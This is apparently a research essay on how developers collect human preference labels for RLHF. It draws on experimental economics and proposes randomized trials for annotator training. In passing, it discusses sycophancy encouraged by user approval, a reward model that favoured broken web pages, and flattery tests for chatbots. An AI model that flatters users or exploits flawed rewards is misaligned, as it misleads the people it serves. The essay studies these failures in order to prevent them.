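The rubrics for ordinary users favoured replies that gave concrete results, even with minor inaccuracies, and that accepted the user's premise in a confident tone. The rubrics for experts emphasised accuracy, exact instruction-following and brief refusals more. This fits the view that approval from ordinary users can encourage sycophancy. But the groups saw different prompts and replies, so Sodhi and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the people alone. The ordinary-user rubrics agreed with their reward model on only about 76% of pairs, so the rubrics leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

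The question people are asked can matter a great deal. In another of Sodhi and colleagues' examples, a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked preferred a page with broken buttons. They suggest adding a separate reward for whether pages work, which would address the problem more directly than training people to judge appearance more finely.

Developers now combine human comparisons with other training signals. OpenAI said in 2025 that it combined many reward signals and was still experimenting with new ones, but it did not publish how it weighted them. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic uses a written constitution to generate AI feedback, and that Meta described most of its training data for Llama 3 as model-generated. For RedNote, Wu and colleagues use language-model judges and fixed rules. These accounts don't show what share of current training depends on people.

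In some of these methods, people help write the criteria. For *CoVal*, another OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked a crowd for the values behind their preferences and turned those values into rubrics for contested prompts. Rubric scores predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to build the rubrics. This check is useful when the true reward is unknown, though it doesn't show that the rankings are good.

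| Source of the reward | Where people's judgements enter | What an intervention on people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | In every label | The guidelines, training or question |
| Thumbs or user choices | In every click | The question and when it appears |
| Language-model judge calibrated by people | In the calibration labels | How experts score and compare examples |
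| Rubrics drawn from a crowd | In the stated values and rankings | How people explain their preferences |
| Written principles | In writing and revising the principles | Who takes part and how they settle disagreements |
| Automatic checks | In choosing what to check | Little once the check exists |

Elicitation can matter just as much when a system uses fewer human labels. RedNote's training set had 500,000 queries, and its system generated 16 answers to each query it trained on. One pass through the set would produce 8 million answers, or 200 for each of the 40,000 labelled samples used to calibrate the scoring system. A mistake in how the experts judged those samples could affect all of training. But a company can much more easily afford to train labellers carefully and check their work repeatedly for 40,000 samples than for Meta's 1.4 million comparisons.

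## What economics learned from testing elicitation methods with assigned values

Economists faced a similar problem long before RLHF. They often have to ask people how much they value a nature reserve or a new product, and they need to know whether their method of asking gives the right answer. One way to check is to test the method first on an object whose value the economists have set themselves. If the method recovers that value, they have some reason to use it to measure values people already hold.

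Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind the first step. An experimenter gives someone a token and promises to buy it back for $2. The token has no other use, so anyone who wants money should value it at $2. Economists call this an induced value. It plays the same role as the assigned reward in the grid world, except that the experimenter pays it in real money. The method works only if people understand how their choices affect their pay, and if the sums are large enough to outweigh effort, boredom and other motives. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid a set amount per session, so although their participants knew what a coin was worth in the game, they had little financial reason to care.

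### Why stating the true value pays

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure is a standard way of asking someone what an object is worth to them. In the selling version, a person holding a token redeemable for $2 states the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated price, the holder sells at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep the token and collect the $2.

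Suppose the random price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $6. The table shows what the holder receives.

| Stated price | If the draw is $1.50 | If the draw is $2.50 | If the draw is $5 | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $5 | $3.25 |
| $2 | $2 | $2.50 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $2 | $2 | $5 | $3.25 |

Someone who states $1 may have to sell a $2 token for $1.50, and someone who states $3 may miss the chance to sell it for $2.50. Stating $2 avoids both mistakes and can never do worse than another answer, because the stated price determines whether the sale happens but not the amount paid.

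But the incentive is weak. With these prices, the average loss from a wrong answer is (stated price − 2)² / 12, so overstating the value by a dollar costs about 8 cents.

### Misstating a value that everyone knows

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the procedure on an object with a known value, and it failed to recover that value. They attribute the failure to some people misunderstanding the rules. These people seemed to treat it as a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price they asked for.

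If random prices range from $0 to $6, someone who holds the $2 token and mistakenly believes they will receive their own stated price would do best to ask for $4. An economist who trusted the procedure would conclude that the token was worth $4 to that person. Because the economist assigned the $2 value, they can see the mistake. If the object were a mug, a seller who values it at $4 and a seller who values it at $2 but misreads the rules would give the same answer, much as the two annotators' labels fit both regret and partial return.

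Cason and Plott conclude that economists should not assume that choices reveal preferences. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated their results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, then tested the explanation in four further treatments.

This misunderstanding could by itself explain the endowment effect, the finding that people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Sellers who expect to receive their stated price will ask for too much, and buyers who expect to pay theirs will offer too little. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested this by first checking whether people could value an object worth a known sum and calculate the payoffs from their choices. The gap remained among those who made no mistakes. So even if a method works for known values, it may be unclear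 what it measures for an object such as a mug. The gap might reflect a real attachment to the mug or some other influence on people's answers.

Experience can also change the values people state. Experienced traders tend to show a smaller gap between their buying and selling values, but people who like trading may have been different to begin with. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, therefore gave people trading experience in a field experiment and found that experience alone could remove the gap. Practice may have corrected a mistake, or it may have changed what people value, for example by leading them to see a mug as merchandise. The trading results alone don't show which happened. Training annotators raises the same question, and their labels alone would not answer it.

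### What people say they would pay

Environmental surveys usually involve neither an induced value nor a real payment. In contingent valuation, the most common method, researchers describe something with no market price, such as protecting a forest, and ask what people would pay for it. The worry is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay when the payment is real.

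Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to ask about hypothetical and real payments. In the median comparison, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one. The mean ratio was higher, at 2.60, because the ten largest ratios averaged 10.3. The other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that explained the extreme cases.

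The gap between stated values and real payments is hard to correct because its size varies. NOAA, the US agency responsible for oceans and the atmosphere, corrected for it by halving stated values. But 70% of the ratios of stated value to real payment were below 2, so halving would have produced a figure below the real payment in most cases. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstated values by a factor of two on average. Even if that average is a fair summary of the field, it would be a poor correction for any one survey.

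Murphy and colleagues also found that the gap between stated and real values grew with the amount people stated. Their basic model predicts that a stated value of $7.18 will be 1.84 times the real one, and a stated value of $26.55 will be 2.59 times the real one. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a study that happens to record a high stated value will also tend to have a high ratio of stated to real value.

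Economists have tried to close the gap between hypothetical and actual values by changing how they ask and by adjusting the answers afterwards. RLHF developers face a similar choice between changing the labels and changing the preference model. In nine studies that reported results with and without some correction, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it. This is encouraging, but it combines the two approaches, so it doesn't show how well changing the question works by itself. The effect of correction also lost statistical significance in one of the main models when Murphy and colleagues replaced a variable for student participants with one for group settings.

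### Warning people about their own bias

The best-known change to the question is an added warning, which economists call a cheap talk script. *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Cummings and Taylor, 1999) made it widely known. An earlier report, *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods* (Cummings and Osborne, 1996), describes experiments with such a script in detail.

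Groups of people, many of them students, voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. In the real votes, everyone paid if a majority said yes. In the hypothetical votes, nobody paid, but the experimenters asked people to vote as they would if the money were real. In a third version, people first heard a warning that lasted about five minutes. It explained that people say yes more often when the vote is hypothetical, suggested why, and asked them to vote as if they would really have to pay.

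The experimenters also tried a form of practice. People voted hypothetically on one cause, then voted on it again for real money, and finally voted hypothetically on a different cause. The table shows the share of yes votes, with the final vote in the last column.

| Cause | Hypothetical | Real | Hypothetical, with warning | Hypothetical, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserves in Georgia | 42.6% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 28.2% |
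| Water-testing guides in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 22.4% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.9% | 48.5% | Not tested |
| A walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 21.6% | 24.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the first three causes, the yes vote was 17 to 19 points lower when the money was real than when it was hypothetical. With the warning, the hypothetical votes did not differ significantly from the real ones, and Cummings and Osborne conclude that the warning appears to eliminate the bias.

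The evidence that the warning eliminated the bias completely is weaker than that. Only 33 people heard the warning about the rainforest, too few to rule out a remaining gap as large as the original one. Pooling the three causes gives a remaining gap of about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 11. The warning probably removed most of the bias but could have left a good part of it. Cummings and Osborne note that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

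The groups also differed in age. For the Albuquerque guides, people in the ordinary hypothetical and real votes averaged about 36 and 35 years old, while those who heard the warning averaged about 22. Cummings and Osborne report that statistical models that accounted for people's characteristics supported their results. The Georgia groups are easier to compare because their average ages were all close to 25, and the warning had a clear effect there too (p = 0.030).

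Another weakness of the original warning was that it told people how earlier groups had voted on the same cause, both hypothetically and for real, and a researcher who has the real result doesn't need the survey. Cummings and Osborne therefore tested a version for the Albuquerque guides that mentioned only the direction of the bias. With this version, 33.9% voted yes, almost the same as with the full warning.

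Even this version assumed that people would overstate their support, but for the Atlanta trail they did not. The share of yes votes was slightly lower in the hypothetical vote than in the real one. Cummings and Osborne could not explain why this cause was different, and they did not try the warning on it because there was no bias to remove. But a researcher who has only hypothetical votes can't know which causes need a correction. If the warning simply makes people say yes less often, it would seem to work on the first three causes but would have made the trail answers less accurate. Similarly, telling annotators that people tend to overrate long replies could make their judgments less accurate when the longer reply really is better.

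#### A warning that experienced traders ignored

List (2001), in *Do explicit warnings eliminate the hypothetical bias in elicitation procedures?*, tested the warning outside the laboratory, in auctions of collectible sports cards. The warning reduced hypothetical bias among ordinary collectors but not among experienced dealers. Other tests of such warnings have had mixed results, and in at least one the warning seemed to help only people who faced higher payments.

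One possible explanation for List's result is that dealers already have firm views about what a card is worth and how to bid, so a few minutes of advice make little difference. A researcher who had tested only collectors would have been wrong about dealers. Developers would risk a similar mistake if they tested an intervention on people recruited online and then used it with doctors or professional writers, whose habits may be the hardest to change.

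A more direct remedy is to let people's answers affect the outcome. *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab* tested this with advisory votes, which a decision-maker would consider without being bound by them. The results suggest bias among people who thought their votes didn't matter, but none among those who thought they did. Annotators' labels usually do affect training, although each is one of thousands. But the bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues found that people can answer differently when they know an AI will learn from their answers, so a developer can't treat this remedy as neutral.

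### Judging answers when there is no true value

Economists often cannot hold a real vote or make people pay, so they look for other signs that the answers measure what they are supposed to measure. Three kinds of test are common.

The first test is whether answers respond to the amount on offer. People should generally be willing to pay more to protect 200,000 birds than 2,000, and fewer should agree to a programme as its price rises. A panel of economists and survey researchers that advised NOAA in 1993 treated inadequate sensitivity to the scale of environmental damage as a sign of an unreliable survey. But it is hard to decide how much sensitivity is adequate. If people offer $40 to protect the smaller number of birds and $41 to protect the larger, their answers differ in the right direction but may mostly express approval of bird protection. Conversely, someone who cares only that the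 species survives could reasonably give the same answer to both questions.

Cummings and Osborne argue that people in their study were not just voting for any good cause, because the hypothetical yes vote ranged from 22% for the trail to 68% for the rainforest. This range is reasonable evidence that people distinguished between causes, but it doesn't show that they would distinguish between one acre of rainforest and a hundred. It also didn't reveal the hypothetical bias, since people can overstate their support for every cause and still rank the causes sensibly.

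The second test is whether different methods agree. For instance, economists can estimate a park's value from how far people travel to visit it, and compare the result with what people say in a survey. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier review that found a correlation of 0.89 between survey values and values inferred from behaviour. But a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors. If everyone stated exactly twice what they would pay, the correlation would still be perfect. Two methods can also agree because they share the same bias.

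The most demanding test compares what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Even this test assumes that real payments measure true values, as Murphy and colleagues state. People may pay less than a cause is worth to them if they expect others to cover the cost, and the experiments with assigned values show that people can make mistakes with real money. Real payments are better evidence than hypothetical ones, but they are still a substitute for true values.

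Economists still disagree about how much these tests can establish. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994 that contingent valuation cannot produce values that match real economic commitments, while Michael Hanemann defended the method that year. *Contingent Valuation*, a survey of the dispute, concludes that careful design can resolve many of the alleged problems and that the literature does not generally support the claim that the method's results are inconsistent with economic theory. Such design helps most with problems that researchers can detect, and some of the most useful evidence about those problems came from experiments with induced values or real payments.

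### What money provides and a preference label does not

Economists can measure errors in stated preferences in dollars. If someone says they would pay $30 for a good but pays only $20, the error is $10, which researchers can compare with errors for other goods. A preference label records only which reply someone chose. If an intervention raises the share of people choosing the warmer condolence letter from 60% to 75%, they may now care more about warmth, or they may care just as much as before but choose more carefully. Under the logistic formula, both changes appear as a larger difference in reward.

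Money also gives people a reason to answer accurately. Someone holding a $2 token loses money by misstating its value, even if only a few cents. A company can't pay annotators for naming the poem they prefer, because it has no way to check. It could pay them for agreeing with one another, but that would reward them for guessing what others like.

Developers could give people another kind of stake by letting them use the reply they choose. Someone who needs to send a condolence letter today has a good reason to choose carefully, which a contractor judging a letter to a stranger lacks. This works only when the person judging the reply also needs it, and their choice is evidence of what they want, which may be flattery. Having a stake also doesn't guarantee that people had a fixed preference beforehand. They may form their view of a letter while comparing it with another, whereas the token was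 worth $2 before anyone asked about it.

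## What evidence would justify use in practice

Developers can't assign a true value to a condolence letter the way an economist can assign one to a token, so they need indirect evidence to justify using an elicitation intervention on open-ended tasks. The further their claim goes beyond what they measured, the stronger that evidence has to be. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

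Saying that training changed the annotators' labels stays close to the measurement, but saying that it produced a better chatbot depends on several further claims, any of which could be false. AI researchers often leave such claims unsupported. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that slightly under half of the benchmarks in that review came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

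### Seven claims and how each could fail

A complete practical case for an intervention rests on seven claims.

| Claim | Smallest adequate design | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels change | Randomly assign people to the old or new procedure and give everyone the same pairs | A precise estimate showing that any change is too small to matter |
| They change towards the target model | List in advance which pairs should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same | Equal movement on both lists, or movement in the wrong direction |
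| People's considered judgement survives | Record each person's careful verdicts before training and compare their later labels with them | Trained people match their own earlier verdicts less often than untrained people do |
| The reward model improves | Fit one to each group's labels and test both on pairs that independent experts have judged | Better predictions of its own group's labels, but not of the experts' verdicts |
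| The trained system improves | Train language models with each group's reward models and measure outcomes that played no part in labelling | No gain, or a gain only in approval |
| The effect holds across people, tasks and time | Repeat the test with other annotators, on other tasks and some months later | The gain disappears or reverses where the developer plans to use it |
| It is the best use of the money | Spend the same amount on more labels, a better preference model or written rubrics | One of these works as well or better |

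Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence for another. In the delivery game, for example, partial return training improved conformance but did not improve the learned reward.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't refute a claim, because the test may have been too small. The developer should decide in advance on the smallest improvement worth having, say 3 percentage points. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 2 points, the intervention has failed. If it runs from −13 to 16, as it might with nine people per group, the test was too small to tell.

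A developer can't tell from labels alone which preference model people follow, so evidence that training has moved them towards a target model has to come from a pattern of changes. For the coding agent that can either write tests or repair a fault immediately, training towards regret should make annotators favour the tests when many faults remain, but not when only one is left and the tests would no longer be worthwhile. If annotators favour tests in both cases, they have probably just learned to prefer tests in general.

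The developer could test whether training preserves people's considered judgement by asking each person, before training, to think hard about ten pairs of letters, read arguments for both sides and give a verdict the next day. A week later, after training, the person would label the same pairs at normal speed. Training that helps people express their values should bring these quick labels closer to their careful verdicts. Some quick labels that differ from the careful verdicts may be better, because people can learn to notice things they missed, so the developer should also ask which verdict they stand by.

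The evidence should also show that training is worth its cost. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid twice as much for a session with training as for one without, so the same budget could have bought twice as many untrained labels. Suppose that an untrained annotator picks the better reply 70% of the time, a trained one picks it 75% of the time, and all annotators make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of five trained annotators would be right 89.6% of the time, while a majority vote of ten untrained annotators, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 90.1% of the time. In this example, the money would be slightly better spent on more untrained labels.

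Extra labels can't correct mistakes that most people share, such as overrating long replies. Annotator training that corrects these mistakes could be worth far more than it costs. Comparing this training with a better preference model requires no new annotators, because the developer can fit that model to the untrained group's existing labels.

### Reward-model scores and the quality of the trained model

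Recent studies suggest that it is risky to assume a more accurate reward model will produce a better chatbot. A developer may be tempted to rely on reward model accuracy alone, because training language models on each group's labels is expensive.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with their performance in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on this task. The second was training a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 17 reward models. Here the score helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped,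 which Malik and colleagues attribute mainly to a mismatch between the model the reward model was built from and the language model being trained. They conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient.

One likely reason for the difference is that picking from 16 replies does not change the language model, while training changes what it writes. The reward model then has to score replies unlike those in the benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading for this reason.

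Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with another reward model, which they treated as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also designed accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. These usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation could still be weak.

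Their explanation is that some errors are harmless and others even help. In a simplified version of training, the model's tendency to give a particular reply grows at the rate

probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model writes a bland but acceptable condolence letter 10% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and a poor one otherwise. The rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, so the average is −0.8. Training pushes the model towards each kind of letter in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 for bland letters and 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for excellent ones, so the push towards bland letters is about nine times as strong, and the model can keep writing them for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave bland letters −1 would get it to excellent ones sooner, even though the error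 would lower the reward model's score on an accuracy test.

An elicitation intervention that helps annotators tell bland letters from poor ones could make the reward model more accurate but training slower. The mathematics covers only a simplified case, and the experiments used a reward model as the true reward, so nobody knows how often this happens with human labels.

Some newer scores may better predict how well trained language models perform. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. On one set of comparisons, the reward models' accuracy correlated at 0.366 with the performance of the language models trained on them, while a score that also reflected reasoning quality correlated at 0.947. Part of the difference arises because all the accuracies fell between about 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with performance.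 *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts the quality of trained models better than other benchmarks do. In both cases, the researchers designed the measure they tested, so independent confirmation would be useful.

For now, developers can use accuracy on expert-judged pairs to reject a bad reward model, but they still have to train language models to find out whether an intervention improves them.

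### A full trial on open-ended prompts

One trial could test most of these claims. Researchers would take prompts from real use, such as requests for letters, personal advice and poems, and have the language model they intend to train write two replies to each.

Recruits would first pass a screening test and give their careful verdicts on ten pairs. The researchers would then randomly assign half to learn the target rule and half to receive placebo training. Separately, they would randomly assign half to answer a neutral question, such as "Which reply do you prefer?", and half to answer a reworded one, making four groups. The researchers could then measure what training does when the question stays the same, which was not possible in the grid-world experiments. Screening people before assigning them also avoids the lopsided exclusions in those experiments.

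The placebo training should last as long as the real training and include as much practice and feedback, so that both groups end up equally tired and familiar with the task. It should also avoid favouring either reply. Practice at working out who a letter is for would be safer than practice at spotting spelling mistakes, which might lead people to penalise misspelt letters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for testing the effect of giving people an AI tool, in which the control group gets an identical interface with the AI features turned off. It also advises analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who ignored their instructions. The guidelines draw on long experience in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI research.

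Each person would then label 50 new pairs, judge five of them again with the replies in reverse order to measure consistency, and relabel the ten pairs they labeled before the training.

To measure accuracy, researchers would ask a panel of experts to judge the same pairs without knowing how any group had labelled them. Each expert would write down a verdict and the reasons for it, read what the others wrote, and then vote again. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that human judgements are useful for validation when others can check how they apply an explicit criterion. The researchers would therefore have to define a good condolence letter before the experts start, and publish the experts' reasons along with their verdicts. They should exclude from the accuracy figure any pairs on which the experts still disagree, and report how many there were. The experts should not have helped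 design the training. Otherwise, trained annotators might agree with them only because both had learned the same standard.

#### Training language models from each group

The researchers could divide each group of 148 people (the next calculation explains this number) into four teams of 37. They would fit a reward model to each team's labels and use it to train a language model, giving 16 language models across the four groups. Because each team consists of different people, the variation between language models within a group would show how much the results depend on who did the labelling.

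With eight language models built from trained annotators' labels and eight from the placebo groups' labels, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half times the usual spread between models. Each team would supply just 1,850 labels, so the researchers would probably have to adjust an existing reward model instead of fitting one from scratch. They should run a pilot to check that so few labels can change the reward model noticeably.

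The language models then need tests that played no part in the labelling:

- A new panel compares their replies to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which.
- Checkers count false statements.
- Each model assesses the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and the researchers measure how much kinder it is to the user.
- People who needed a real letter report a week later whether they sent it and how much they had to change.

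*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that several measures can agree because they share a bias. For example, users, experts and a language-model judge might all prefer flattery, but the poem test would reveal that bias.

The researchers would pre-register the study by publishing their outcome measures, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting any labels. They would name one main outcome for the labels and one for the language models, so that they couldn't later pick whichever measure looked best.

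### How many annotators the trial needs

The main outcome for the labels is how often they match the experts' verdicts. Suppose the rate is 70% with placebo training and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If every label were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 labels

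The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The middle term measures how much individual labels vary, and the 0.05 is the rise to be detected.

Labels from the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number of labels needed. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises by a factor of 5.9. Each group then needs about 7,400 labels from 148 people, and the four groups need 592 people in total. With ten people per group, as in most of the grid-world experiments, a study could reliably detect only a rise of about 17 points or more.

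Asking each person for more labels helps surprisingly little.

| Labels per person | People per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 238 | 2,380 |
| 50 | 148 | 7,400 |
| 100 | 137 | 13,700 |

At this correlation, one person's labels are never worth more than ten independent ones, so the trial needs at least 125 people per group however many labels each person gives. The correlation is a guess, but a pilot could estimate it. The trial would need 87 people per group if the correlation were 0.05, and 270 if it were 0.2.

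*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise each group to about 250 people. It also cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large when other researchers repeat a study. If the real rise were 2.5 points, detecting it would take about four times as many people.

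The four-group design partly makes up for this. If training works equally well with either question, the researchers can pool the groups and detect a rise of about 3.5 points with the original 592 people. But they could reliably detect that training works better with the new question only if the two effects differed by about 7 points or more.

The labelling is affordable for a developer that already buys human data. The 592 people would make about 38,500 judgements, which would cost around $19,000 at the 50 cents per label that Ghafouri and colleagues used in their estimate. The careful verdicts, training sessions, experts and computing would cost extra. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and says developers throw away much of the first batches while they settle on goals and methods. Developers could assign annotators at random during that stage and learn from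 work they would otherwise discard.

### Predicting whether an effect will transfer

Before running the full trial, a developer could test the intervention first on tasks with assigned rewards, then on language tasks with checkable answers, and finally on open-ended tasks, predicting the size of the effect at each stage before measuring it.

Suppose the intervention trains people to read both replies to the end. In the first stage, people learn a points table for letters, which might include a large penalty for asking the bereaved person for a favour. The true reward is known, as in the grid worlds, but the task uses text. In some pairs, the only important difference is a bad last line. Anyone who notices it picks the right letter, and everyone else guesses. If training raises the share who notice from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these pairs rises from 80% to 90%.

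The second stage uses factual answers, some of which contradict themselves in the last sentence. If people notice these contradictions as often as they noticed the bad lines, accuracy should again rise by 10 points on the pairs that contain them and stay the same on the rest. In the third stage, people judge ordinary condolence letters without a points table. The researchers add a tactless last line to some of the letters, and the prediction is the same.

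These tests can be small because each prediction is specific. To detect a rise from 80% to 90%, each group needs about 200 independent labels, or 35 people who each judge 12 such pairs, assuming the same correlation as before. Among unedited letters, perhaps one pair in four depends on the last line, so the predicted rise over all pairs would be only 2.5 points. A developer who tested the training only on unedited letters could easily miss a real effect.

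A failed prediction would also be informative. If training helps people catch contradictions but not tactless lines, they may be reading the tactless lines and not minding them, in which case more practice in careful reading won't help. Writing the prediction down before the test matters because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards, as the failure of regret training in the space game was.

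Training towards regret could go through similar stages. The checkable stage might use unfinished coding attempts with automatic labels, and the open-ended stage might use unfinished plans for a memorial service.

Correct predictions at all three stages would be good evidence that the intervention works as the developer thinks. But an added tactless line is easier to judge than most differences between letters, and economists' experiments with mugs show that success with assigned values doesn't guarantee success when values aren't assigned.

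### How much proof each use needs

A company doesn't need a trial with hundreds of annotators to justify a change of wording that costs almost nothing and can be reversed the next day. It could collect labels with the old and new wording, train a model on each set and show the two models to random groups of users. It would need about 39,000 users per group to detect a change from 50% to 51% in some measure of success, which a popular product can easily reach. Companies can also pay for such comparisons. According to Lambert, Arena, which runs a public site for comparing language models, was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within eight months of launching a testing service for businesses.

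Approval alone can't be the measure of success, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. A company that rewords the question it asks annotators could count how often users have to ask again, and could refuse to release a model that does worse on fixed tests for false statements and flattery. It could do this without knowing whether the new wording moved annotators towards a target preference model or preserved their considered judgement. But it would need to know that to claim that the new question reveals what people really value.

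If the annotators' job is to apply a company's policy, the main test is whether training makes them agree more often with the policy's designers on new cases.

A safety claim needs much more evidence. Suppose a company says that its annotator training makes a chatbot safer for people in crisis. A reply that encourages a harmful plan may please both the user and the annotator, so the company needs tests that would catch such a reply even if everyone liked it. Clinicians could judge replies against written criteria without knowing which model produced them, and other testers could try to provoke dangerous answers. After release, the company could investigate reports of harm.

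Serious failures may be rare, so these tests must be large. If a model answers 3,000 test prompts without failing, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. To show that training halves a failure rate of 1%, the company would need to check about 4,700 replies from each model, and more if the replies tend to fail together. It would also have to train several models per group, as in the full trial, to rule out a lucky training run as the cause.

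Sometimes no established test exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines evidence about properties such as situational awareness in AI systems, and omits the usual check against an accepted standard because those properties have none. Without such a standard, a developer has to rely on several imperfect tests, preferably ones unlikely to fail for the same reason. Until those tests show a benefit, the developer could reasonably adopt a new question because it did well with users, but would have no grounds for calling it a safety measure.
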